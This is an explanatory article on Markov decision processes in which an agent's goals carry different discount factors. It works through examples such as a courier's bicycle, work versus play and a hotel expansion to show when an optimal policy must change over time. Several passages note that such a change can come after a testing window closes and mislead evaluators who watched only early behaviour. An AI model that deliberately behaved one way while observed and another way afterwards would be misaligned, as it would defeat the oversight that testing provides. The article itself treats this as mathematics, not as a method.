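# Whether agents with goals on several time scales must behave differently early and late in deployment

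## Why an agent with one discount factor need not change over time

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly. The agent can be a person, a firm or a computer program. At each step it observes a state, picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a next state. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there or how long it has been running. Kallenberg, in *Finite State and Action MDPs*, takes Richard Bellman's book on dynamic programming as the starting point of the field, and lists uses including stock-keeping, queues and machine repair.

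An agent with a single goal and a single discount rate need not behave differently early and late in its deployment, the period in which it is at work. The reasoning for this is short, but part of it fails when an agent has goals on several time scales, such as one mostly about the next few steps and another that reaches far ahead. Whether such an agent must change its behavior over time depends on which part fails.

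### A courier's bicycle

For example, a courier starts each week with a bicycle that is either good or worn. With a good bicycle, the courier earns 10 that week, and the bicycle has a one-in-five chance of being worn by the next. With a worn bicycle, the courier can either keep riding, which brings in 6 and leaves the bicycle worn, or send it for service, which brings in nothing that week but returns the bicycle to good condition.

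To compare plans, the courier needs one number for a whole stream of earnings. The usual choice is the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, earnings of 10 count as 9 if they come next week and as about 3.5 if they come in ten weeks. Interest is one reason to discount. Another is the risk that everything stops: if the job has a 10 per cent chance of ending after each week, expected earnings without any discounting come to exactly this sum with γ = 0.9.

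With γ = 0.9, riding a worn bicycle forever is worth 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60. For the plan of servicing it whenever it is worn, let G be the value of starting with a good bicycle and W the value of starting with a worn one. Then G = 10 + 0.9(0.8G + 0.2W) and W = 0.9G, so G ≈ 84.7 and W ≈ 76.3. Servicing a worn bicycle is therefore better than riding on, since 76.3 is more than 60. A much less patient courier with γ = 0.5 rides on, because that is worth 12 and servicing is worth about 9.1.

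### Kinds of policy

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action, possibly at random, given what the agent knows. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, Feinberg and Shwartz sort policies by the information they use. A history-dependent policy can use every past state and action, such as "service a worn bicycle unless the last repair failed within a week". A Markov policy, or time-dependent policy, uses the current state and the step number, such as "ride on until week 10, service after that". A stationary policy uses only the current state, such as "service whenever worn". Every stationary policy is also a Markov policy, and every Markov policy is also history-dependent, because a history-dependent policy is allowed to use the history but doesn't have to.

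A deterministic policy picks one action with certainty, while a randomised policy assigns probabilities to actions, as when the courier tosses a coin to decide what to do with each worn bicycle. Feinberg and Shwartz warn that the field has no standard terminology, and some writers use "deterministic" only for policies that are also stationary. Below, "deterministic" means only "without randomness", and a stationary policy may be randomised.

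An agent can do equally well without most of this information. Derman and Strauch showed, as Kallenberg sets out, that for any policy and any starting state, some Markov policy produces the same probability of every state and action at every step. An expected sum of rewards depends only on those probabilities. So an agent that knows the state and the step number can forget how it got there without reducing that sum, however it discounts, even with several discount factors. The remaining question is whether it can also forget the step number.

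### The theorem and its proof

An agent with one discount factor can act optimally without changing its behaviour over time. In any finite MDP (one with finitely many states and actions) that runs for ever with one reward and one constant discount factor below 1, some optimal policy is stationary and deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. No other policy does better from any starting state, even if it uses memory or randomness. The textbook chapter *Markov Decision Problems* credits this theorem to the statistician David Blackwell (1965).

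The core of the explanation is a piece of algebra. Split the discounted sum at step t:

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵗ⁻¹rₜ₋₁ + γᵗ(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …)

By step t the agent can no longer affect the part before the bracket. The bracket contains the original sum, now starting from the agent's current state. The factor γᵗ in front shrinks every option's value in the same proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Seen from the first week, a bicycle that is worn in week 20 is worth 0.9²⁰ × 76.3 ≈ 9.3 under the service plan and 0.9²⁰ × 60 ≈ 7.3 under the other. Both values are nearly nine tenths smaller than in week 20, but the service plan is still worth more.

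Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, traces the fact that an agent with one discount factor need not change over time to the "memory-less" property of the exponential function: the relative value of two dated rewards depends on the gap between the dates, not on how far off they are. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting*, give an example in which an agent can have 100 at step 3 or 110 at step 4. With a factor of 0.75, the later reward is worth 82.5 at step 3, so the agent takes the 100, whether it is asked at step 0 or step 1. With a factor of 0.95, the later reward is worth 104.5, so the agent waits, whenever it is asked.

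*Markov Decision Problems* gives the remaining step from an unchanging ranking to an unchanging policy. Suppose an optimal policy acts differently after two histories that end in the same state. One continuation is worth at least as much as the other. Since rewards and probabilities depend only on the current state, the agent could follow that continuation after either history without losing anything. Repeating this over all histories gives a stationary policy that is as good as the original.

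That is the intuition. The formal proof goes through the Bellman equation, which defines the best attainable value v(s) from each state s:

v(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the immediate reward, and p(s′|s,a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The right-hand side turns any guess at v into a new guess. If it is applied to two different guesses, the largest gap between the results is at most γ times the largest gap between the originals, so the equation has exactly one solution. An agent that takes a maximising action in each state attains that solution, and no policy can exceed it. Randomising cannot help, because an average over several actions is never above the best of them. The step number t does not appear in the equation. For the patient courier with a worn bicycle, the two entries are 0.9 × 84.7 ≈ 76.3 for service now and 6 + 0.9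 × 76.3 ≈ 74.6 for riding one more week first. Putting off the repair therefore lowers the value, measured from the week of the decision, by about 1.6, whether that is week 1 or week 500.

### Deadlines and drifting discount factors

The theorem no longer holds if the process has a known end date, even for an agent with a single goal. In an example from *Markov Decision Problems*, an agent can wait, which earns 5 a step, or cash in once for 10 and earn 2 a step from then on. If the process stops after T steps and all steps count equally, the best plan is to wait T − 1 times and cash in at the last step. The agent therefore acts differently at the end, although it has been in the same state until then. With no end date and a discount factor of 0.9, it should wait forever, for a discounted total of 50, compared with 28 from cashing in at once.

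A discount factor that varies with time can also make the optimal policy depend on time. *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the general case, in which an optimal policy selects an action for each pair of state and time. So an agent may well change its behavior because a deadline is near or because its discount factor has changed. Neither reason depends on having several goals. The more interesting claim is that an agent with several goals may have to change even when it faces no deadline and each goal keeps a constant discount factor.

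### What counts as a change, and what "must" requires

An agent behaves differently early and late if its probability of taking some action in the same state changes over time. A courier who rides a bicycle for eleven weeks and sends it for service in the twelfth has not changed in this sense if the bicycle first became worn in week twelve, because a single stationary policy can prescribe riding a sound bicycle and servicing a worn one. A courier who tosses a coin to decide whether to service a worn bicycle has not changed either, even if one bicycle is serviced and the next is not. The courier's behaviour has changed if the chance of servicing a worn bicycle rises from 30 per cent in the first month to 70 per cent in the tenth.

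This definition depends on what counts as the state. If the state includes the date, so that "worn" becomes "worn, week 12", no state ever recurs and every time-dependent policy counts as stationary. This is a legitimate technique, and *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting* (Carmon and Shwartz, 2008) uses it to extend ordinary results to problems with several discount factors. But it would make the question about early and late behaviour trivial, so for that question the state has to leave out the step number and anything that merely counts steps.

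The theorem for one discount factor guarantees that at least one optimal policy is stationary, but it does not rule out other optimal policies that change over time. At γ = 15/22, about 0.68, riding on and servicing are worth exactly the same to the courier, who could service worn bicycles in even weeks and ride on in odd ones and still act optimally. This courier's behaviour changes without having to, so a change alone does not show that an agent must change. The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* call such ties extremely common, since any action with an exact duplicate produces one.

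To show that an agent must change over time, one has to show that every optimal policy changes, not just one of them. This means that no stationary policy, even a randomised one, is optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz proved in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* that when an agent maximises a sum of rewards with different discount factors, every stationary policy can fall short of the best value by more than some fixed amount, even with finitely many states and actions.

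### The argument, premise by premise

A theorem about optimal policies is still some way from a conclusion about what an agent will do. The full argument runs as follows.

1. The agent's goals have different discount factors.
2. The goals conflict, in states that the agent meets both early and late.
3. The agent carries out the plan that was best at the first step.
4. The agent can tell how much time has passed.
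5. Therefore its behaviour changes over time, and tests confined to the start of a deployment can mislead.

Having several goals is not enough to satisfy the first premise. If two goals have weights w₁ and w₂ and share a discount factor, their weighted sum at step t is γᵗ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂). This is a single reward with a single factor, so the theorem still applies. The goals do have to be added, however. Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* that if the agent combines its totals non-linearly, the best policy may be non-stationary for that reason alone. It is also easy to imagine goals with different factors. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis (2023) mentions a household robot that serves a married couple, and sees no reason to assume that husband and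 wife are equally patient. One of the goals may also be a limit, such as a cap on a discounted cost, rather than something to maximise. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* covers this case.

"Time scale" is loose shorthand here, since the premise is strictly about discount factors. A single discount factor is often read as the chance of surviving each step, as with the courier's job. But Feinberg and Shwartz caution in *Mixed Criteria* that problems with mixed discount factors cannot in general be read as problems with several time scales.

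The second premise matters because if the same action is best for every goal in every state, the agent has nothing to trade off, whatever the goals' discount factors. If the goals conflict only in a state that the agent visits once, at the start, there is also no later visit to compare with the first.

The third and fourth premises are about the agent rather than its goals. The theorems describe the plan that is best when judged from the first step. An agent that replans at every step, as if that step were the first, may never reach the later part of the original plan. An agent also can't follow a policy that depends on the step number if it has no clock and can't work out the step number from what it sees or remembers.

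The conclusion also makes two claims, that an agent's behaviour changes and that the change misleads testers. Testers observe the agent during some stretch of steps, the evaluation window. A change misleads them only if it happens after the window closes and they take what they saw inside it as a guide to later behaviour.

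## Two goals with different discount factors

An agent with two goals needs a single score to compare plans, just as the courier did. The usual way to get one is to discount each goal's rewards at that goal's own rate and add up the totals. If one goal pays aₜ at step t and the other pays bₜ, the score of a policy is the expected value of

u(a₀ + αa₁ + α²a₂ + …) + v(b₀ + βb₁ + β²b₂ + …)

The two discount factors are α and β, and the weights u and v set how much each goal counts at the start. α is the larger factor, so the first goal is the patient one and the second is the impatient one. This kind of score is called a weighted discounted criterion, and it can have any finite number of terms. Carmon and Shwartz leave the weights out of their formula because doubling a goal's weight has the same effect as doubling its rewards.

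### Where such sums come from

Carmon mentions a manager with several projects, each on its own time scale, and an investor with several streams of income. An agent that works for several people may also have to combine their different degrees of patience. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) cites a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, in which differences between countries accounted for only 13.5 per cent of the variation in patience and the rest was among people in the same country.

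A second discount factor can come from falling costs, without anyone being impatient. Feinberg and Shwartz give the examples of production costs that fall as a manufacturer gains experience and computer parts that get cheaper every year. Suppose a firm discounts money by a factor of 0.95 a year and rents computing power whose price drops by 30 per cent a year. The rent for year t then counts 0.95ᵗ × 0.7ᵗ = 0.665ᵗ as much as the rent for year 0, while steady sales in year t count 0.95ᵗ as much as sales in year 0. The firm's plan therefore has a discount factor of 0.95 for sales and 0.665 for rent, even though the firm has one owner and one interest rate.

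Learning curves fit this pattern only if they approach their floor exponentially. In Carmon's version, a cost starts high and falls toward a floor, following c₁ + c₂gᵗ with g below 1. Multiplying by an ordinary discount factor γ gives c₁γᵗ + c₂(γg)ᵗ, a sum of two terms with discount factors γ and γg. But Carmon adds that learning curves more often follow a power of time, and those curves don't split into two discounted terms.

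### Work and play

The smallest example has one state and two actions. In Pitis's model of procrastination, an agent chooses at every step between work and play. Play pays 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, because its pleasure is mostly about today. Work pays 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway and a day's delay hardly matters. Both goals start with a weight of 1. Four plans score as follows:

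- Always play: 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00
- Always work: 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00
- Play once, then always work: 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 = 3.20
- Play twice, then always work: 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 = 3.18

The best plan is to play at step 0 and work at every later step. The agent's choice at one step doesn't affect its options at later steps, so each step can be optimized separately. At step 0, play adds 0.5 to the score and work adds 0.3. At step 1, play adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work adds 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Play loses half its value with each further step and work loses only a tenth, so work stays ahead. There are no ties, so every optimal policy follows this plan.

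A stationary policy can't do this. With only one state, such a policy is a single number q, the probability of working at each step. Its expected score is 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. A fair coin scores 2.00, and the best choice, q = 1, scores 3.00. Randomising therefore doesn't help, and every stationary policy falls at least 0.20 short of the optimum.

This loss is about 6 per cent of the best score, so an agent that accepts 94 per cent could work all the time. The loss can be much larger with other numbers. If work gives a reward of 0.01 per step with a discount factor of 0.99, and play gives 0.9 with a factor of 0.1, then always working and always playing each score 1, as does any random mix of the two with fixed probabilities. Playing twice and then always working scores about 1.97. With two goals whose rewards are never negative, the loss can't exceed half of the best score, because the best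 score is at most the sum of what each goal could reach by itself, and some stationary policy achieves at least the larger of those two amounts.

Pitis defends adding the goals up with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. The theorem assumes that the agent's overall preferences, and its preferences under each goal, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility. It also assumes that the agent is indifferent between two prospects whenever they are equally good under every goal. The agent's overall value must then be a weighted sum of its goals' values, plus a constant. When the goals belong to different people, the theorem also requires everyone's preferences to rest on the same probabilities, a caveat Pitis acknowledges.

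### What a clock adds

The gap of 0.20 is an instance of the fixed shortfall that Feinberg and Shwartz proved possible in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994). They also showed that the shortfall disappears if the policy can depend on time. A finite MDP has an optimal deterministic policy that stops changing after a finite number of steps.

The proof that a clock is enough turns the problem into one with a single discount factor. Carmon lays out the construction, which goes like this for work and play:

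1. Add the step number to the state. The agent is now in "step 0", "step 1" and so on, and each action moves it on by one.
2. Discount everything by the larger factor, 0.9.
3. Shrink the payment for play to make up for this, multiplying it by (0.5/0.9)ᵗ at step t. Play then pays 0.5 at step 0, about 0.28 at step 1 and about 0.15 at step 2. Work still pays 0.3.

Every plan has the same score as before. At step 1, for instance, play still contributes 0.9 × 0.278 = 0.25. But there is now only one reward and one discount factor, so the ordinary theorem applies, and some optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the enlarged state. (The enlarged problem has infinitely many states, but the theorem still holds because the rewards are bounded and each state has finitely many actions.) Since the enlarged state consists of the old state and the step number, this policy is time-dependent in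 the original problem.

The construction proves only that a clock is sufficient. It also works when both factors are equal and no clock is necessary, so examples such as work and play are needed to show that a clock can be necessary.

The clock can take other forms. Pitis has the agent keep a running weight for each goal and update it after every step. With constant discount factors, these weights contain the same information as the step number. The price of the firm's computing power could also serve as a clock. If it falls by exactly 30 per cent a year, anyone who knows the starting price can work out the year from the current price.

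*Multi-objective discounted reward verification in graphs and MDPs* (Chatterjee, Forejt and Wojtczak, 2013) considers an agent that has to reach a given value on each goal separately, whereas Pitis's agent maximises a sum. When each goal has its own discount factor, this agent needs memory, as Pitis's does, and sometimes also has to randomise. An agent that maximises a sum never has to randomise if it has a clock.

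### How the weight shifts

With one discount factor, the argument for a stationary policy depended on taking a common factor γᵗ out of everything from step t onwards. With two, the part of the score that the agent can still affect at step t is

uαᵗ(aₜ + αaₜ₊₁ + …) + vβᵗ(bₜ + βbₜ₊₁ + …)

and there is no common factor to take out. Each bracket looks the same as it did at the start, but the weights in front have changed from u and v to uαᵗ and vβᵗ. The relative weight of the patient goal is therefore

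(u/v) × (α/β)ᵗ

Since α is larger than β, this grows without limit. For work and play it is 1.8ᵗ:

| Step | Value of playing, seen from the start | Value of working, seen from the start | Relative weight of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.270 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.243 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 0.063 | 0.219 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 0.105 | 357 |

Play yields 0.5/0.3 ≈ 1.67 times as much as work. The agent should switch to work once the relative weight of work exceeds this ratio, which happens at step 1.

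Economists have the same formula for a planner who decides on behalf of a patient and an impatient person. In Pakhnin's survey, the planner's original plan stays optimal at the next date only if the planner multiplies each person's weight by that person's discount factor and rescales the weights to add up to 1. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5 and equal starting weights, the patient person's weight rises from 50 per cent to 64 per cent after one step, 76 per cent after two and 99.7 per cent after ten. A planner who went back to equal weights at each date would be solving a different problem every time, and resetting the weights in this way would keep Pitis's agent playing for ever.

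The shift always runs from the impatient goal to the patient one, and the initial weights can only delay it. If play started with ten times the weight of work, the agent would play for five steps instead of one. A small difference between the factors also only slows the shift. With factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the patient goal's relative weight takes about 65 steps to double. Pakhnin describes an extreme consequence, which the economist Truman Bewley proved in 1982 for people in one economy who differ in patience. In any efficient allocation, the consumption of everyone except the most patient person eventually falls to zero or towards it, however small the differences.

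Behaviour can change in stages. Suppose Pitis's agent can also work half a day, which gives a reward of 0.3 towards play and 0.15 towards work. At step 0 this adds 0.45 to the score, less than the 0.5 from playing. At step 1 it adds 0.15 + 0.135 = 0.285, more than either playing or working full time. From step 2 on, full-time work is best. The agent therefore plays, then works half a day, then works full time, for a total of about 3.22.

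### Goals can conflict even with identical rewards

In the work-and-play example, the two goals reward different actions. *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) showed that two goals can conflict even when they reward the same actions. In its example, Alice and Bob own a hotel that earns each of them 3 million dollars a year. They can expand it once. That year, each pays 1 million and earns nothing, and from the next year on each earns 6 million a year. Alice's discount factor is 2/3 and Bob's is 1/3.

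Alice alone would expand at once, which is worth 11 to her, compared with 9 for never expanding. Bob alone would never expand, because that is worth 4.5 to him and expanding at once is worth only 2. A manager who maximises the sum of their totals should do neither:

| Plan | Alice | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 11.00 | 2.00 | 13.00 |
| Expand after one year | 10.33 | 3.67 | 14.00 |
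| Expand after two years | 9.89 | 4.22 | 14.11 |
| Expand after three years | 9.59 | 4.41 | 14.00 |
| Never expand | 9.00 | 4.50 | 13.50 |

The best plan is to leave the hotel alone for two years and expand it in the third, even though the hotel is in the same state in all three years. So two goals conflict whenever they favour different actions after each is discounted at its own rate, even if the payments are identical.

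A manager without a clock can do somewhat better by tossing a weighted coin each year to decide whether to wait, which delays the expansion by a random number of years. Bahmani and colleagues give a score of 13.67 for one such policy, more than any deterministic stationary policy achieves. (They print the chance of waiting as 1/4, but that would score 13.25. The 13.67 is for a chance of 3/4.) The best chance of waiting is about 0.81, which scores 13.68. This is still 0.43 less than the plan with a clock, because the expansion sometimes happens too early and sometimes far too late.

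A designer might accept that loss to get a simpler rule, but the simpler rule is harder to find. Bahmani and colleagues proved that deciding whether any stationary policy reaches a given score is NP-hard, at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method stays fast as the problem grows. The result holds even with two people and identical rewards. The best time-dependent policy can be computed in polynomial time, provided the discount factors aren't extremely close together.

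### When no change is needed

Neither different discount factors nor a conflict between the goals is enough on its own to force an agent to change its behavior over time. Some stationary policy is optimal in each of the following cases.

If both goals in the work-and-play example had a discount factor of 0.9, play would be worth 5 and work 3, so the agent should always play. Goals with the same discount factor can be added into a single reward, so an agent that serves a thousand equally patient people has no more reason to change its behavior over time than an agent that serves one.

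**One action is best for every goal.** Suppose the agent finds a job it enjoys, which gives a reward of 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work. Taking that job at every step scores 1.00 + 3.00 = 4.00, and no plan can beat this because each goal already has its highest possible total. The same holds in a larger MDP if a single stationary policy is best for each goal under that goal's own discount factor.

**The patient goal outweighs the impatient one from the start.** If play were worth 0.25 instead of 0.5, work would already have the higher value at step 0 (0.30 against 0.25), and the shift would only increase its lead. The agent would work from the first step onwards, even though its goals have different discount factors and conflict at every step. More generally, if the best stationary policy for the patient goal is also best for the sum at step 0 from every starting state, it remains best at every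 later step. The agent's behaviour therefore changes only if the impatient goal has enough weight at the start to affect what the agent does.

**The conflict arises at only one date.** The date has to be fixed in advance, so it isn't enough that the agent meets the choice only once. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Pitis's agent gets its only choice between work and play at step 0 or at step 5. At step 0 it should play. At step 5 it should work, because seen from the start, work is then worth about 0.177 and play about 0.016. The agent's policy for the same state depends on the date, even though no single run would show it changing its mind.

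### Discount factors as chances of survival

The courier's discount factor could stand for the chance that the job survives each week, and two factors might be read in the same way, with each goal having its own chance of ending. Feinberg and Shwartz list systems with several unreliable components among the applications of multiple discount factors. The technical-report version of *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* also names "systems with different time-scales" as a use, although the abstract of the journal version does not.

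Feinberg and Shwartz caution against reading sums of rewards with different discount factors as processes with several time scales, because Shwartz showed in *Death and Discounting* that such sums generally model a process in which the agent has only partial information.

The difference arises because an agent that saw one of two processes end would turn to the one that remained, whereas the end of a single process leaves nothing to decide. The weighted discounted criterion does not account for this response, because it multiplies each reward by the probability that its source still exists at step t, regardless of what has actually happened by then.

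Pitis's example shows how much this can matter. The survival version below and its numbers come from neither Pitis nor Shwartz. Suppose rewards no longer lose value with time, but their sources can disappear. After each step, the opportunity to enjoy play ends for good with probability 0.5, and the opportunity to benefit from work ends for good with probability 0.1. The two endings are independent, and the agent's choices don't affect them.

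In the first case, the agent sees neither the endings nor its own rewards. At step 1, play still gives a reward with probability 0.5, so its expected reward is 0.25. Work still gives a reward with probability 0.9, so its expected reward is 0.27. The expected rewards match those in the original problem at every step. The agent should play once and then work, for an expected total of 3.20, and it needs a clock to do so.

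Now let the agent see which opportunities remain. As long as play is available, it pays 0.5 and work pays at most 0.3, so the agent should play. Once play has ended, it should work. It collects the full expected reward from play, which is 1.00. It also earns 0.3 at every step at which play has ended and work has not, and the chance of that at step t is (1 − 0.5ᵗ) × 0.9ᵗ. Adding this up over all steps gives

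0.3 × (1/(1 − 0.9) − 1/(1 − 0.45)) ≈ 2.45

for an expected total of about 3.45. Seeing the endings is therefore worth about 0.25 to the agent.

This agent doesn't need a clock, because its rule is "play if play is available, otherwise work". That rule is stationary as long as the state includes which opportunities remain. An observer would usually see the agent play for a while and then work, but the switch would follow a visible event, the end of play, just as the courier has the bicycle serviced when it is worn. If play were still available at step 50, the agent would still be playing. The agent that can't see the endings has only the step number, and uses it to estimate what has probably ended.

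Any dependence between when work ends and when play ends affects only the agent that can see the endings. If work could never end before play, the chance that only work remained at step t would be 0.9ᵗ − 0.5ᵗ, and that agent's total would drop to 3.40. The other agent would still get 3.20, because its expected reward depends only on how likely each opportunity is to last, considered separately.

Whether an agent needs to change its behavior over time can therefore depend on why its goals have different discount factors. If the factors stand for endings that the agent can observe, the weighted discounted criterion is the wrong model, and a stationary policy may be best. If they come from people's impatience or from prices that fall on a fixed schedule, the agent has no ending to observe, and in an example like work and play the best plan still depends on the date.

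## When the change comes and whether behaviour settles

The switching time is the step N from which an optimal policy is stationary, and it is 1 in the work-and-play example. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that every finite MDP whose goals have constant discount factors has such a step, though the agent may change its behaviour more than once before it. *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards* extends the result to agents that must also keep discounted costs within limits.

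The proof comes with an algorithm, which finds the final policy and puts an upper bound on N.

### The algorithm

Carmon describes the algorithm for any finite number of goals. It first multiplies each goal's rewards by its weight, so later steps can ignore the weights. It then proceeds as follows.

1. Find the best policy for the most patient goal, as if it were the only one. In every state, keep the actions that are optimal for this goal and cross out the others.
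2. Measure the smallest mistake. Taking a crossed-out action once, and acting perfectly for the patient goal afterwards, lowers that goal's total by some amount. The smallest such amount, over all states and all crossed-out actions, is ε.
3. Find the first step at which all the other goals together can no longer outweigh a mistake of size ε, even if the mistake raised their totals from the lowest possible to the highest possible.
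4. Break any ties. If several actions remain in some state, they are equally good for the patient goal, so that goal can drop out of the calculation. Repeat the first three steps with the next most patient goal, using only the remaining actions. Stop when every state has one action left or when no goals are left. In the second case any of the remaining actions will do.
5. Work out the early steps backwards. The agent's policy from step N on is now known. Given that policy, find the best action in each state at step N − 1, then at step N − 2, and so on back to step 0.

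With two goals, a patient one with factor α and an impatient one with factor β, the third step looks for the smallest n at which

αⁿ × ε > βⁿ × D

D is the largest gap, across all states, between the impatient goal's highest and lowest possible totals from the same state. With more than two goals, the right-hand side has one such term for each less patient goal. Since β is smaller than α, the right-hand side shrinks faster than the left, so the condition eventually holds.

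### Why a later mistake is impossible

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal plan takes a crossed-out action at some step n, after the condition has begun to hold, in a state the agent has some chance of being in. From that step on, the patient goal's total is at least ε below its maximum, because nothing the agent does later can make up for the mistake.

If we replace the rest of the plan with the policy that is best for the patient goal, the patient goal's total, measured from the start, rises by at least αⁿε. The impatient goal's total falls by at most βⁿD, since D is the largest difference any two policies can produce. The gain is larger than the loss, so the new plan scores higher than the supposedly optimal one, which is a contradiction.

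The argument applies to every optimal time-dependent policy, not only the one the algorithm finds, which is needed to say that agents "must" behave differently. Once the condition holds, an optimal policy can choose an action that is worse for the patient goal only in states the agent has no chance of reaching. In the states it can reach, the agent is free to choose only between tied actions.

### Two worked examples

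In the work and play example, the patient goal is work, with a reward of 0.3 and a factor of 0.9. Under this goal, working forever is worth 3.00, and playing once and then working is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70, so ε is 0.30. The total from play can be anything between 0 and 1.00, so D is 1.00. The condition is therefore 0.9ⁿ × 0.30 > 0.5ⁿ × 1.00. It fails narrowly at n = 2, where the two sides are 0.243 and 0.250, and holds at n = 3.

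The bound is 3, but the agent switches from playing to working at step 1. The bound is later than the switch because D includes all the play the agent could ever enjoy, whereas playing for one more step adds only half of that. The backward calculation corrects this by starting from the fact that the agent works from step 3 on. Working is then also better at steps 2 and 1, and playing is better at step 0.

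The courier's bicycle has two states, so the backward calculation is longer. Suppose the courier now rides on behalf of two partners, who both benefit from the same earnings. One has a discount factor of 0.9, and the other has a factor of 0.5 and ten times the weight. The patient partner still loses about 1.63 if the courier puts off a service by a week, so ε is about 1.63. The impatient partner still prefers riding on, by 12 to 9.09. Multiplying that difference by ten gives a D of about 29.1, and the condition first holds at n = 5.

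The backward calculation starts from there. At step 4, the patient partner would lose 1.07 from one more week of riding and the impatient partner would gain 0.91, both valued as of the start, so the courier should service worn bicycles at that step. At step 3 the loss is 1.19 and the gain is 1.82, so riding on is better, as it is at steps 2, 1 and 0. The courier therefore keeps riding a bicycle that is worn in one of the first four weeks, but sends an equally worn one for service in any later week.

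### A small weight only delays the patient goal

A one-state example shows how long the delay can be. At each step the agent can serve either an impatient goal, which gives a reward of 1 and has a discount factor of 0.9, or a patient goal, which gives a reward of w and has a discount factor of 0.99. It should switch to the patient goal at the first step t where w × 0.99ᵗ exceeds 0.9ᵗ. In the last row of the table, the two discount factors are closer together.

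| Factors | w | First patient step | Algorithm's bound | Gain over the best stationary policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.1 | 25 | 49 | 71% |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.01 | 49 | 73 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 and 0.99 | 0.001 | 73 | 97 | 0.4% |
| 0.98 and 0.99 | 0.1 | 227 | 613 | 1.0% |

Making w ten times smaller delays the switch by only about 24 steps, because the switching time depends on the logarithm of w:

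t > log(1/w) / log(α/β)

Even with w at one millionth, the patient goal would determine the agent's behaviour from step 145 on. Bringing the factors closer together delays the change much more. With 0.98 in place of 0.9 and w still at 0.1, the patient goal takes 227 steps to prevail instead of 25. Someone who watched the first 70 steps in the third row would see the agent serve only the impatient goal, with no sign that its behaviour would change three steps later.

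This matters less in practice, as the last column shows. With w at 0.001, an agent that never switched would lose less than half a per cent of the best score. The theorem is about exactly optimal agents, and the case for a late change weakens quickly if the agent is only nearly optimal. In the work-and-play example, everything from step 44 on adds less than one per cent to the score, so an agent that accepts a loss of one per cent can do anything from that step. Carmon uses the same fact to show that, for any tolerance above zero, some policy within that tolerance is stationary from some step on, and that the stationary part can be chosen arbitrarily. Exact optimality therefore fixes an agent's late behaviour apart from ties, but near-optimality hardly constrains it, so any further limits would have to come from something other than the score.

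### Ties and near-ties

The agent's final policy can depend on tiny differences in a discount factor, as a small model from Carmon shows. An agent that is "down" can stay there and earn 6 a step, or spend one step moving "up" permanently, earning nothing in that step and 8 in every later one. With a discount factor of 0.75, the two choices tie, because staying is worth 6/0.25 = 24 and moving is worth 0.75 × 8/0.25 = 24.

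We now add an impatient goal with a factor of 0.25, which gives a reward of 100 for every step spent up. Both actions score the same on the patient goal, so the algorithm goes to its second round, where moving scores higher. The agent should therefore move up whenever it is down, however late that is.

If the patient goal's factor is 0.7499, staying is better for that goal by about 0.003. This is now the smallest mistake, and the first round crosses out moving. The agent should still move up if it is down at any of the first nine steps, but from step 9 on it should stay. With a factor of 0.749 the change comes at step 7, and with 0.74 at step 5. As the factor approaches 0.75, the switching time grows without limit, and at 0.75 the change never comes.

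Carmon showed that exact ties of this kind are rare. Only finitely many discount factors produce a tie, leaving aside policies that are equivalent at every factor and factors arbitrarily close to 1. A designer could therefore avoid the later rounds of the algorithm by nudging the patient goal's factor. But the smaller the nudge, the smaller the mistake it creates and the later the bound, so the backward calculation is longer.

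The same model also shows that the patient goal need not prevail even when its relative weight grows without limit. Carmon let the patient goal's discounting follow the average of 0.75ⁿ and 0.25ⁿ, while the impatient goal's stayed at 0.25ⁿ. The patient goal's relative weight still grows without limit, and judged by that goal alone, staying down is now clearly better, with a value of 16 against 13.3. Yet the best plan is to move up at whatever step the agent finds itself down.

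This happens because the two actions still tie in the slowly fading part of the patient goal, which follows 0.75ⁿ. Moving up causes that goal a loss only in the part that follows 0.25ⁿ. Seen from the start, the loss at step n is 2.7 × 0.25ⁿ and the impatient goal's gain is 33.3 × 0.25ⁿ, so the gain is always about 12 times the loss. A patient goal prevails only if the loss from acting against it fades more slowly than the other goals' gain. A constant discount factor for each goal ensures this, because the smallest mistake is then the same size at every step.

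### Why the number of choices has to be finite

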